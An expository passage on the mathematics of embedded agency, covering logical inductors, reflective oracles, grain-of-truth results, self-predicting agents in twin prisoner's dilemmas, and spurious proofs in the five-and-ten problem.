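We can picture the inductor as trading in a market that opens once a day, forever. Every sentence φ has a share that pays 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. On day n the inductor posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 and must buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at that price. This price is its probability for φ on that day.

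A theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved sentences. By day n the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The inductor should assign sensible probabilities to sentences long before they reach the list.

A trader is a rule that produces an order each day, based on that day's prices and all earlier ones. An order to buy 3 shares of φ at 0.4 and sell 2 shares of ψ at 0.3 costs 0.6. Traders must be efficiently computable, which means that a program can write out the rule for day n in time polynomial in n. Their orders must also depend continuously on prices. For example, a trader may not switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5, but it may switch gradually between 0.49 and 0.51.

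The prover never settles some sentences, so we need a way to value shares in them. A world is plausible on day n if it makes each sentence true or false, follows the rules of logic for words such as "and" and "not", and makes everything the prover has listed by then true. A trader's worth in a world is its cash plus the value of its shares there. The trader *exploits* the market if its worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

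Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 and a trader buys one share every day. If the prover publishes the sentence on day 10, the trader has never risked more than 5 and gains 0.5 on every later purchase, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 0.2 and ten of ψ at 0.3 cost 5 in total, and once the prover publishes "φ or ψ", they are worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

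The limit on losses excludes reckless strategies. A trader might buy 10 shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100, then with 1,000. Every batch makes money, but the trader's possible loss grows without limit, so the strategy does not count as exploitation.

### What the criterion implies

If the price of φ kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining about 0.2 each time. Each sentence's price therefore converges to a limit. The limits are coherent, since a trader could also profit from any lasting incoherence, but the prices on any given day may be incoherent.

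The inductor also learns patterns before the prover can confirm them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general. PA can still prove it for each particular input, by running the program. If the day-n price of the claim about input n kept dropping below 0.99, a trader could buy it, wait for the run to finish and collect 1. So the price of that claim on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the run takes. Even if the inductor cannot predict which of the three outputs will appear, its prices for them will add up to nearly 1. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the inductor gives each possible digit a price of about 0.1.

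The same reasoning applies to consistency. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, the probability an inductor assigns on day n to "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1. The same holds for ZFC if ZFC is consistent, even when the inductor learns only from the theorems of PA, a much weaker theory. By contrast, proof-based agents that justified each successor by proving its axioms sound had to accept weaker axioms each time.

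This trust covers only proofs up to a stated length. PA neither proves nor refutes the general sentence "PA is consistent", and the limiting price of any such sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1. In the limit, the inductor is therefore certain of every instance but not of the general sentence, which violates the Gaifman condition. No better algorithm could avoid this. Its limiting prices would still be definable in arithmetic, as the values that the daily prices approach, and *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* shows that no coherent assignment definable in arithmetic satisfies the Gaifman condition.

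### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm has to set prices based on the traders' orders, which themselves depend on the prices. It can do this because each trader supplies a formula for its order, so the algorithm can work out what the trader would do at any price.

1. **List the traders.** Go through all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, run each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If it outputs a valid trading rule in that time, use the rule, and otherwise make no trade for it. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list, and only the first n traders take part on day n.
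2. **Give them budgets.** For each trader k and each whole number b, make a copy that can lose at most b. If an order could cost a copy more than it has left in some plausible world, shrink the order. For example, a copy with 2 left whose order could lose 4 trades half as much.
3. **Combine the copies.** Multiply the orders of each copy by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and add them all up. Even if every copy loses its whole budget, the total loss is only 2. If some trader exploits the market, one of its copies does too. The combined trader then also exploits it, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.
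4. **Find prices.** For each sentence that the combined trader might trade, take a trial price and add the number of shares it would buy at the trial prices, counting sales as negative. Replace any result above 1 by 1 and any result below 0 by 0. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem some set of prices is a fixed point.

At a fixed point, the combined trader buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0, so it can't make a profit in any world. Suppose the trader buys 3(0.4 − x) shares of a sentence priced at x. The adjustment turns x into 1.2 − 2x, and the fixed point is 0.4, where the trader buys nothing. Repeating the adjustment from any other price never reaches 0.4. The prices end up alternating between 1 and 0, much as the values alternate in Greaves's version of the promotion case.

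An exact fixed point may be irrational, so the algorithm searches through all finite tables of fractions and accepts the first one at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ in any world on day n. These gains add up to no more than 1 over all days. The combined trader therefore does not exploit the market, so no efficiently computable trader does either.

### A sentence about today's price

For each day n, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence χₙ with

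χₙ ↔ Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.3.

This is the 2013 sentence W with a date attached. A share in χₙ pays 1 if its own price on day n is below 0.3, and nothing otherwise. *Logical Induction* proves that if we replace 0.3 with any fraction p strictly between 0 and 1, then Pₙ(χₙ) converges to p. We can see why for p = 0.3 by looking at the traders who profit when the price is away from 0.3.

Suppose the price is 0.28 or less on infinitely many days. One trader buys a full share at prices up to 0.28, part of a share between 0.28 and 0.29, and nothing at 0.29 or above. Whenever it buys, the price is below 0.3, so χₙ is true. The price on day n is the output of a program that halts, so the prover eventually confirms χₙ and the share pays 1. The trader gains more than 0.7 per share, and it limits its risk by never holding more than one unconfirmed share. Its gains would grow without limit, which the criterion rules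 out, so the price can be 0.28 or less on only finitely many days.

If the price were 0.32 or more on infinitely many days, another trader could sell one share on each of those days, and smaller amounts as the price falls from 0.32 to 0.31, where it stops selling. The sentence is false whenever this trader sells, so the trader keeps the whole price, more than 0.3 per share. Similar traders exist with limits as close to 0.3 as we like on either side, so the price must converge to 0.3.

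The price cannot stay on one side of 0.3 either. If it were always slightly below, every χₙ would be true, and a trader could profit by buying one share a day. If it were always 0.3 or slightly above, every χₙ would be false, and a trader could profit by selling. If a fraction q of the sentences are true, a trader who buys one share a day at about 0.3 makes an average of about 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3 per share, which is zero when q = 0.3. The theorem on bias in *Logical Induction* implies that the fraction of true sentences so far comes arbitrarily close to 0.3 again and again, although it may not settle there.

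The difficulty that the button program raised remains. On any particular day, the inductor's price is about 0.7 too low or about 0.3 too high, but no efficient trader can profit from these errors in the long run. If the button program uses a logical inductor as its predictor every day, the predicted probability of pressing approaches 1/2, and the fraction of days on which the program presses keeps returning close to 1/2. The program behaves somewhat like the one that randomises, although every step is deterministic.

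In logical induction, a trader's orders must change continuously with price, so they can't respond sharply to an arbitrarily small difference. If a trader could buy χₙ whenever its price was below 0.3 and sell it otherwise, no price would balance its orders. This limit is similar to the one in the 2013 construction, which avoided paradox by using strict inequalities that left the agent slightly uncertain about its own probabilities.

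### Knowing its own prices

The inductor also learns its current prices for ordinary sentences. Take any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ, with lower and upper bounds aₙ and bₙ and a margin δₙ that shrinks to 0. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that:

- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is not strictly between aₙ − δₙ and bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

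For example, if the price of φₙ stays at 0.62, the inductor eventually assigns probability close to 1 to the statement that this price is between 0.61 and 0.63. This is a computable counterpart of the 2013 reflection principle, which requires certainty from the start.

The theorem guarantees nothing about a price within δₙ of one of the bounds, and the price of χₙ is that close. The argument that P(W) is exactly 0.3 still works with near-certainty in place of certainty, so for any efficiently computable margin, such as 2⁻ⁿ, the price of χₙ is eventually within that margin of 0.3.

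### Trusting its later prices

A self-modifying agent also needs an opinion about what it will believe later. Let m be a later day, such as 2n or 2ⁿ, and let Eₙ be the inductor's expected value on day n. *Logical Induction* proves that

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ)) → 0.

In the long run, the inductor never expects its price for φₙ to rise or fall on average. If it expected the price to rise, it would already have raised the price.

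A reasoner's present probability can equal its expected future probability even if it doesn't trust its future self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. Suppose a reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.5 and is certain that its future self will learn whether φ is true, then assign it 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The expected future probability is 0.5, the same as the present one, but the reasoner doesn't trust its future self.

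If the inductor trusted its later prices, it would now give φ a probability of at least p on the supposition that its later price for φ is above p. This principle resembles "if S is provable, then S", with a high later price in place of a proof. But the inductor should not accept it in every case. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its price on day m is below 0.5. On the supposition that this price is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, and the inductor should give it a probability near 0. The inductor can do better here than its later self because the supposition specifies exactly which side of the threshold the later price falls on.

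The theorem therefore blurs the supposition. Let I be 0 if Pₘ(φₙ) is at most p, and 1 if it is at least p + δ, rising in a straight line between them. Count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

Eₙ(φₙ × I) ≥ p × Eₙ(I),

apart from an error that vanishes as n grows. Suppose p is 0.9 and the inductor expects I to be 0.5. It must then expect φₙ × I to be at least about 0.45, which amounts to giving φₙ a probability of at least 0.9 in the cases where its later price is high. If we ask about the sentence that denies its own later price, given that this price is extremely close to 0.5, the inductor answers "roughly 0.5".

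Cieśliński and colleagues derived a contradiction by applying van Fraassen's rule, which requires exact deference, to an agent's present probabilities. The blurred rule avoids the paradox and still lets the inductor defer to its later self about ordinary mathematics.

### How long the agent would have to wait

All of these theorems describe what happens as n grows, but no program can calculate how long that takes. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any error ε and compute a day after which the sentence's price would stay above 1 − ε if it were a theorem. We could then decide whether any φ is a theorem by searching for a proof of φ while also searching for an error and a day after the computed one on which the price is too low. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so the second succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences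 are theorems of PA, so no program can compute such a day for every sentence and error.

Early prices can be arbitrarily bad, even for the first million days, because traders can gain only a finite amount in that time and the criterion allows this. The self-reference theorems also apply to infinite sequences of similar sentences. *Logical Induction* acknowledges that, for a single sentence about the inductor's price on a particular day, it is hard to say whether the inductor will have learned the connection in time. An agent considering a single irreversible rewrite of its code faces the same problem.

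The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it tries price tables one at a time, checking each against every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can carry out exactly but that has influenced practical methods. An agent also can't direct the algorithm to focus on the question it needs answered, such as whether a proposed rewrite is safe.

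### Trusting its later actions

An agent can trust its later beliefs without trusting how it will act on them. The self-trust theorem covers only the agent's probabilities, but a decision to keep or replace a choice routine depends on the actions the routine will take.

A tiling result for logical inductors covers a narrow case. On every turn, an agent chooses 0 or 1, taking whichever action its inductor currently expects to bring more utility. The utility is a computable function of the whole sequence of actions, and later actions matter less and less. Rescaling utility on each turn keeps the differences between actions from shrinking to nothing. Under one further assumption, the agent comes to expect at least as much utility from making its own choices as from letting an efficient program make its next few choices. This holds for any such program that picks actions without looking at the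 agent's prices or surroundings.

For a single turn, this follows from the choice rule, because the expected utility of the agent's own action is at least as high as that of the program's. For more turns, the proof applies the same rule to the agent's later expectations, using the theorem that present expectations match expected future ones. The proof assumes that the agent expects the same utility from "whatever I choose" as from the specific action it will choose, even if another program has chosen its last few actions.

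An environment can break this assumption by predicting the agent's action and rewarding only the other one. "Whatever I choose" is then worth 0. But the agent cannot tell which action it will take, so it assigns actions 0 and 1 an expected utility of about 1/2 each. If the environment keeps predicting what the old code would do after a rewrite, the agent has a reason to rewrite itself.

The restriction on the other program is more serious. The proof has to replace "what the program will do" with a definite list of actions, so the agent must be able to work out those actions in advance. This rules out successors that respond to observations or to their own improving beliefs, even though under the Vingean principle an agent should be able to trust such successors.

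The result also covers only a fixed number of turns. With two possible actions, there are 2ᶜ possible histories of c turns, and the agent's expectations must behave well after each one, which they do only in the limit. Extending the plan by a turn every day might add new conditions faster than the agent learns to meet the old ones. A long plan is like a swim to a distant island, which is worthwhile only if the agent keeps going. If the agent is 99.9% sure of each of a thousand strokes, independently of the others, it puts its chance of arriving at about 37%, so it may stay on the shore even though swimming is the better plan.

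The agent also has little reason to defer to a later self that will have forgotten something it knows now, and it gets no evidence about rewrites it never tries. This setup does not cover updateless choice.

Trust can also be a problem between two separate reasoners. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, now studies a model in which one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents AI progress. The aim is to find out when one inductor should trust the other, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS. The self-trust theorem does not settle this, because it compares prices in a single market on different days. Two inductors that learn from the same theory will eventually agree about everything it proves or refutes, but they can settle on different prices for the sentences it leaves open.

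## Can agents predict themselves exactly if borderline answers are random?

A logical inductor predicts itself well only in the long run, and no program can calculate how long that takes. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that gives exact answers from the start. Any program can consult it about any program, including ones that also consult it. When a question has no stable answer, the oracle answers at random, which removes the contradiction that made the button program unpredictable.

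Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced these devices, and Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, extended the definition to programs that may never finish. A question names a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M may toss coins and may itself call the oracle. The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every M and p:

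- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, it answers yes.
- If M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, it answers no.
- Otherwise it may give either answer, or answer yes with any fixed probability.

If M always outputs 0 or 1, the last rule applies only when M outputs 1 with probability exactly p. If M might run forever, the rule can apply to a range of values of p. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise never finishes. The oracle must answer yes for p below 0.5 and no for p above 0.7, but it can answer anything in between.

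### A program that does the opposite

Suppose M queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q is below 1/2, M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then always answer yes, so q = 1, which is a contradiction.
- If q is above 1/2, M outputs 0 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then always answer no, so q = 0, which is also a contradiction.
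- If q = 1/2, M outputs each number half the time. Neither of the first two rules applies, so the oracle may answer at random.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers yes to this question with probability 1/2. If M's query uses 0.3 instead of 1/2, the same argument gives 1 − q = 0.3, so the oracle answers yes with probability 0.7.

The button program read the number p from memory, and its response jumped at 1/2. M gets only a yes or a no from the oracle, not the value of q, so its behavior changes smoothly as q changes. Asking more than once doesn't create a jump. If M asks three times and does the opposite of the majority, it outputs 1 with probability 1 − 3q² + 2q³, which is still 1/2 at q = 1/2. For any fixed limit on the number of calls, the probability that M outputs 1 is a polynomial in the oracle's answer probabilities, so it has no jumps.

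M can also learn its own probability to any precision, because the oracle answers yes when asked whether that probability exceeds 0.499 and no when asked whether it exceeds 0.501. M can therefore predict the probability exactly, but not which number it will output this time.

### Why such an oracle exists, and why no computer can run it

The existence proof resembles the one for the 2013 probabilities and uses the same infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. We represent an oracle as a point in a cube with one dimension for each question, where each coordinate is the probability that the oracle answers yes to that question. For each oracle O, let F(O) be the set of oracles that answer correctly about programs that consult O. A fixed point of F is an oracle that answers correctly about programs that consult it.

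F(O) is never empty, because M cannot output 1 with probability above p and also output 0 with probability above 1 − p. It is convex, because each coordinate must be 1, must be 0, or can be anything from 0 to 1. The graph of F is closed because the rules use strict inequalities. If M outputs 1 with probability above p when it consults O, then its probability of outputting 1 within some finite number of steps is already above p. M can ask only finitely many questions in those steps, so the probability also stays above p with any oracle that answers those questions with nearly the same probabilities as O.

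For suitable finite sets of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues give a more concrete proof using a game in which each question has a player who chooses yes or no. The payoff for yes is the probability that the program outputs 1, and the payoff for no is p, so the player prefers yes exactly when that probability is above p. Extra players supply independent copies of the answers for programs that call the oracle several times. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's probability of choosing yes is an acceptable answer for the oracle, so any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can find these answers.

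No program can compute the probabilities of a reflective oracle's answers in general, even to within 1/3. If one could, another program could use it to find the oracle's answer about its own output and then output the opposite. This second program tosses no coins and always finishes, so the oracle must either always answer yes or always answer no about it. An estimate to within 1/3 can tell these cases apart, so the program would contradict the oracle.

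Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning a program can print guesses for each answer that converge to the right value. Nobody can tell from the guesses when they have become accurate. The program builds larger and larger tables of answers. The kth table covers the first k questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. The program rejects a table if running the programs in those questions for k steps exposes a wrong answer. An infinite sequence of tables that pass this test, each refining the one before, converges to a reflective oracle.

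These oracles cannot be used to find out which programs halt, because they may answer either yes or no about programs that never output anything. The answers about these programs could therefore encode any sequence. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* points out that not every reflective oracle is limit-computable.

### Players who can read each other's code

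In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs, neither can always predict the other, because whichever player is about to lose would switch.

Fallenstein and colleagues give each player a reflective oracle and a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u(heads) − u(tails) + 1) / 2,

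where u is the player's expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1. The player asks whether E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is yes. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and suppose the second player chooses heads with probability h. For the first player, heads is worth h and tails is worth 1 − h, so E outputs 1 with probability h. The first player therefore chooses heads if h is above 1/2 and tails if it is below. The second player does the reverse, so the only consistent outcome is for both to choose heads half the time.

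Such agents play a Nash equilibrium in any game of this kind, and for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads them to play it. When a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one occurs. For example, if two drivers must each choose a side of the road, both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria.

### The grain of truth problem

These players know the program of the world they are in. A learning agent instead assigns prior probabilities to a set of hypotheses and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that when such agents play a repeated game, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium if each acts optimally given its beliefs and has a *grain of truth*. An agent has a grain of truth if its prior gives positive probability to the way the others actually behave.

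That condition is hard to meet because the others are learning agents too. Leike and colleagues give an example in which it is met, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player has a prior over a set of policies that cooperate until some round t or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The set also includes the policy with no such round, which defects only after its opponent does. The best response to any prior over this set is also in the set, so both players have a grain of truth.

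If we add tit for tat, which repeats the opponent's last move, the set may no longer contain the best response. We could add that response too, but this would change the other player's beliefs and therefore its best response, which might be missing from the first player's set. A suitable set must contain the best responses to beliefs about the set itself.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has the same problem. Its hypotheses are all the environments that programs can generate. It gives simpler ones more prior weight and plans for the highest expected total reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI.

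Leike and colleagues replace ordinary programs with programs that can call a reflective oracle. The agent finds what one of these programs predicts by binary search, querying the oracle about a threshold and halving the remaining range each time. This works even for programs that may run forever, because the oracle's answers fill in the missing probability. The agent's overall prediction is a weighted average of these predictions, so a program with the oracle can produce it. The agent also queries the oracle to find which action has the higher expected value. The whole agent is then a program with access to the oracle, and each agent's hypotheses include a world containing several such agents.

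A grain of truth ensures good predictions, but not good choices in an unknown environment. An agent may never try an action that it wrongly believes would do permanent damage. Leike and colleagues therefore also consider agents that use Thompson sampling, repeatedly drawing a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting as if it were true. These agents explore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium in any unknown computable environment.

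*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* also constructs a class of policies that meets Kalai and Lehrer's requirements. Players who learn this way don't have to start in equilibrium. In rock, paper, scissors, an agent whose opponent usually plays rock will play paper instead of randomising. The players approach equilibrium only as they learn about each other.

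### Predicting actions and observations together

AIXI has hypotheses about its environment but none about itself. Self-AIXI, a variant that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, also has hypotheses about its own policy. It chooses the next action that would be best if it later behaves as it predicts. But it keeps the two sets of beliefs separate, so it learns nothing about the world from observing its own actions.

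*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a single set of hypotheses called universes. A universe is a program that generates the agent's actions and observations in alternation, so it describes both the agent and everything around it. The agent's prediction, ρ, is the average of all the universes' predictions, weighted by the universes' current probabilities. After each action or observation, the agent gives more weight to the universes that made it likely.

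ρ therefore contains a self-model, which predicts the next action, and an environment model, which predicts the next observation given that action. If the true universe has positive prior weight, both models converge to the true probabilities. The difficulty is that the true universe includes the agent, so changing the prior or the planning method also changes what the prior has to contain.

Meulemans and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to choose actions. The first ignores the self-model and finds the best plan for the whole future. The second plans a fixed number of steps ahead and uses the self-model to predict what the agent will do after that. If the agent always plans one step ahead, the self-model should gradually learn this. Planning one step ahead with that self-model then amounts to planning two steps ahead. As this repeats, the agent might eventually act as if it planned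 without limit.

This does not always happen. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that the condition needed for it would hold for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disprove this by constructing a computable environment and a simplicity-based prior for which an agent with a fixed planning depth never comes to act optimally by its own beliefs. The agent has a grain of truth throughout, so accurate self-prediction is not enough to make it act optimally. If its planning depth grows without limit over time, it does approach optimal planning.

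### Cooperating with a twin

These agents follow evidential decision theory, so they judge an action by what they should expect given that they take it. Fallenstein and colleagues instead use causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what the action would cause, as if something outside the world had set it. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an outside intervention is the wrong model for an agent whose deliberation is part of the world. They also note that today's large AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions.

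Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the twin does, a player gets 1 more by defecting, so a causal agent defects and both players get 1. An evidential agent that knows it faces a copy expects the copy to make the same choice. It therefore expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

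Now suppose the agent only suspects that the other player is a copy, and cares only about the current round. Let β be its probability that the other player is a copy, and let c be its probability that an unrelated player would cooperate. The expected rewards are

- cooperate: 2(β + (1 − β)c)
- defect: 1 + 2(1 − β)c.

The difference is 2β − 1, so the agent cooperates when β is above 1/2, whatever the value of c.

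In a repeated game, β changes with experience. Meulemans and colleagues consider two copies that start with the same prior probability α of facing a copy. They always make the same move, which is what the copy hypothesis predicts. If m is the prior probability that an unrelated player would have made all the moves seen so far, then

β = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

Suppose α is 0.3, and m falls from 1 to 0.5 after one round of mutual defection and to 0.3 after two. Then β rises from 0.3 to about 0.46 and then 0.59, so the agents defect twice and cooperate from the third round on. But if an unrelated player has a 10% chance of defecting forever against a defector, m never falls below 0.1 while both defect, so agents with an α of 1/11 or less defect forever.

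The method can fail against a stranger who happens to defect in the same rounds as the agent. The agent may become convinced it faces a copy, cooperate, and get nothing. The mismatch would then prove that the stranger is not a copy, and the agent would defect from then on.

Whether the agents cooperate depends on α, which Meulemans and colleagues defend by appeal to simplicity. A universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so it should get more prior weight. But this compares individual pairs, and there are many more possible pairs of different agents than of identical ones, so the argument does not establish how large α should be in total.

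They also prove that simplicity-based priors always link an agent's beliefs about its policy with its beliefs about its environment, and that this link is arbitrarily strong for some pairs of policy and environment. But the theorem does not give the strength of the link in any particular game.

### Equilibria that rest on untested beliefs

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent correctly predicts what actually happens and follows the policy that is best given its beliefs, including what its own actions tell it about the other agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games where everyone sees all the moves, if each agent has a grain of truth and gives every possible history some probability.

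Mutual cooperation in a single twin prisoner's dilemma is one of these equilibria, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. Each agent is certain that both will cooperate, so it gives defecting probability zero, and its beliefs must separately specify what it would expect if it defected. To do this, Meulemans and colleagues give "both cooperate" probability 1 − ε and "both defect" probability ε, then let ε shrink to 0. An agent that defects then expects its twin to defect too, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2. If we instead gave probability ε to "I defect and my twin cooperates", defecting would look worth 3 and the equilibrium would disappear. The players' actions would not reveal which belief was right, because neither player defects in the equilibrium.

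A stricter concept, the *embedded equilibrium*, requires all agents to evaluate such deviations using one shared description of how their policies are related. Agents in repeated games approach an embedded equilibrium if they all have the same prediction ρ, but in general there are subjective equilibria that no embedded equilibrium reproduces.

The guarantee becomes very weak when agents have private observations and must learn what rewards they will get. The agents still approach a version of the subjective equilibrium that allows for their private but correlated histories. But for any environment and any deterministic policies, some set of beliefs makes those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. An agent might believe that any change in its behavior would be evidence that it lives in a terrible world. It would then never change, and so never discover its mistake.

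In this wider setting, an agent can also cooperate with its twin without hypotheses about itself. If it gives enough prior probability to an environment that copies its moves, it will cooperate under the same condition on α, for the mistaken reason that its move *causes* its twin's. Modeling itself as part of the world would give the agent a better reason to cooperate, but the cooperation itself comes from the prior.

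### The reflective universal inductor

The agents still need a set of universes that includes ones containing such agents. Reflective oracles provide one. Meulemans and colleagues construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a prediction ρ that averages over programs that can query ρ itself. A program can query whether, after a given history, ρ gives the next bit a probability above p. The answer must be correct unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may be random. They prove that such an inductor exists for every suitable prior, but do not know whether it is unique.

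| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a question is about | The output of any program | The prediction ρ |
| Programs that may never finish | It assigns their missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily | Their missing probability stays out of ρ |
| Priors | Agents can have different priors | All agents share one prior |
| Number of questions | No limit | A limit for each output bit, set before the first question |
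| Planning | Over an unlimited future | Approximate, over finitely many steps |

The inductor is closer to ordinary Bayesian prediction, because programs that produce nothing don't affect the forecast. Its main drawback is the limit on questions. Even one step of exact planning can require infinitely many questions, since the agent needs the exact value of everything it expects to happen later, so agents that use the inductor have to approximate. If they plan further ahead and approximate more accurately over time, they have a grain of truth and approach the same kind of equilibrium as agents that use a reflective oracle, apart from a shrinking error in their choices.

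### Self-prediction without self-modification

No computer can run these agents. A practical version would have to replace the oracle with a trained model and would probably lose its grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how quickly the benefits would fade as the approximation gets worse.

All the agents must also consult the same device. Its answers are already consistent, so the agents don't have to reason about each other to agree. Meulemans and colleagues call this a precomputed consistency, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* describes the assumption as hard to justify. There is no reason two programs written by different people would share the random answers that decide between equilibria.

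The theory covers an agent that predicts itself but does not rewrite itself. The agent learns over time, and its self-model predicts the effects of that learning, but it chooses every action by the same rule. Meulemans and colleagues list safe changes to an agent's own decision algorithm or goals as an open problem.

Their two planning methods would treat such a change differently. An agent that plans its whole future assumes that it will choose every later action, so it could overlook that worse code would make those choices after a rewrite. An agent that plans a few steps ahead uses its self-model for everything after that, so it could in principle predict that the new code will act differently. But its self-model learns from past behavior, which includes no examples of how the agent acts after a rewrite it has never tried.

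## How can an agent judge an action it is sure it will not take?

To choose between two actions, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each one. If it knows its own code, it may be able to work out which one it will take. Ordinary logic and probability theory then give it no useful answer about what would happen if it took the other.

In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So an agent that proves it will not press a button can also prove both "if I press, I gain a million" and "if I press, I lose a million". An agent that uses probabilities has to divide by an action's probability to calculate the action's expected utility, which is impossible if that probability is zero. A coherent agent that knows its own deterministic code and input has this problem with every action except the one it will take.

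### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they act on, uses this five-and-ten problem to show how a logical agent can make the wrong choice. Let A be the bill the agent takes and U the amount it ends up with. The agent's code is:

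```
search for a proof of X
if there is one: take 5
else: take 10
```

Here X is the sentence "if A = 5, then U = 5, and if A = 10, then U = 0". The agent takes the five, even though its code allows this only if it has proved that the ten is worth less.

1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. The agent finds the proof and takes the five, so A = 5 and U = 5.
3. The first half of X is then true. The second half is also true, because A is not 10.
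4. So if PA proves X, then X is true. PA can derive this from the code, so it proves □X → X.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

A real search has to stop at some proof length. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches, so a long enough search still finds the proof.

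The PA theorem "If A = 10, then U = 0" is true because the agent does not take the ten. The agent does not take the ten because it has proved this theorem. Researchers call such a proof spurious.

An agent that looks for a proof of one particular sentence may seem contrived. A more natural agent looks, for each action a, for a proof of some sentence of the form "if A = a, then U = u", and takes the action with the highest u. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explains when this agent also fails. Suppose PA proves that A = 5. Then PA also proves that A is not 10, and therefore that if A = 10, then U = 0. If the agent finds this proof before the proof that taking the ten gives U = 10, it takes the five. So if PA can establish that the agent would find the bad proof first, PA proves "if 'A = 5' is provable, then A = 5", and by Löb's theorem it proves A = 5. The problem arises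 because the agent knows the order in which it searches.

The agent could look for short proofs first, which works in the simplest case because the proof that taking the ten dollars pays 10 is very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) points out that a spurious proof can be shorter than the natural one. This can happen if the world runs a long calculation before paying out the ten dollars, because only the natural proof has to follow the calculation.

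In Slepnev's main example, an agent receives a proof from a separate program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. The program searches only for a proof that favours the five, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. If proofs compare actions in this way, checking them is not enough to protect an agent from an untrusted adviser, such as the component that suggests actions in Fallenstein and Soares's design.

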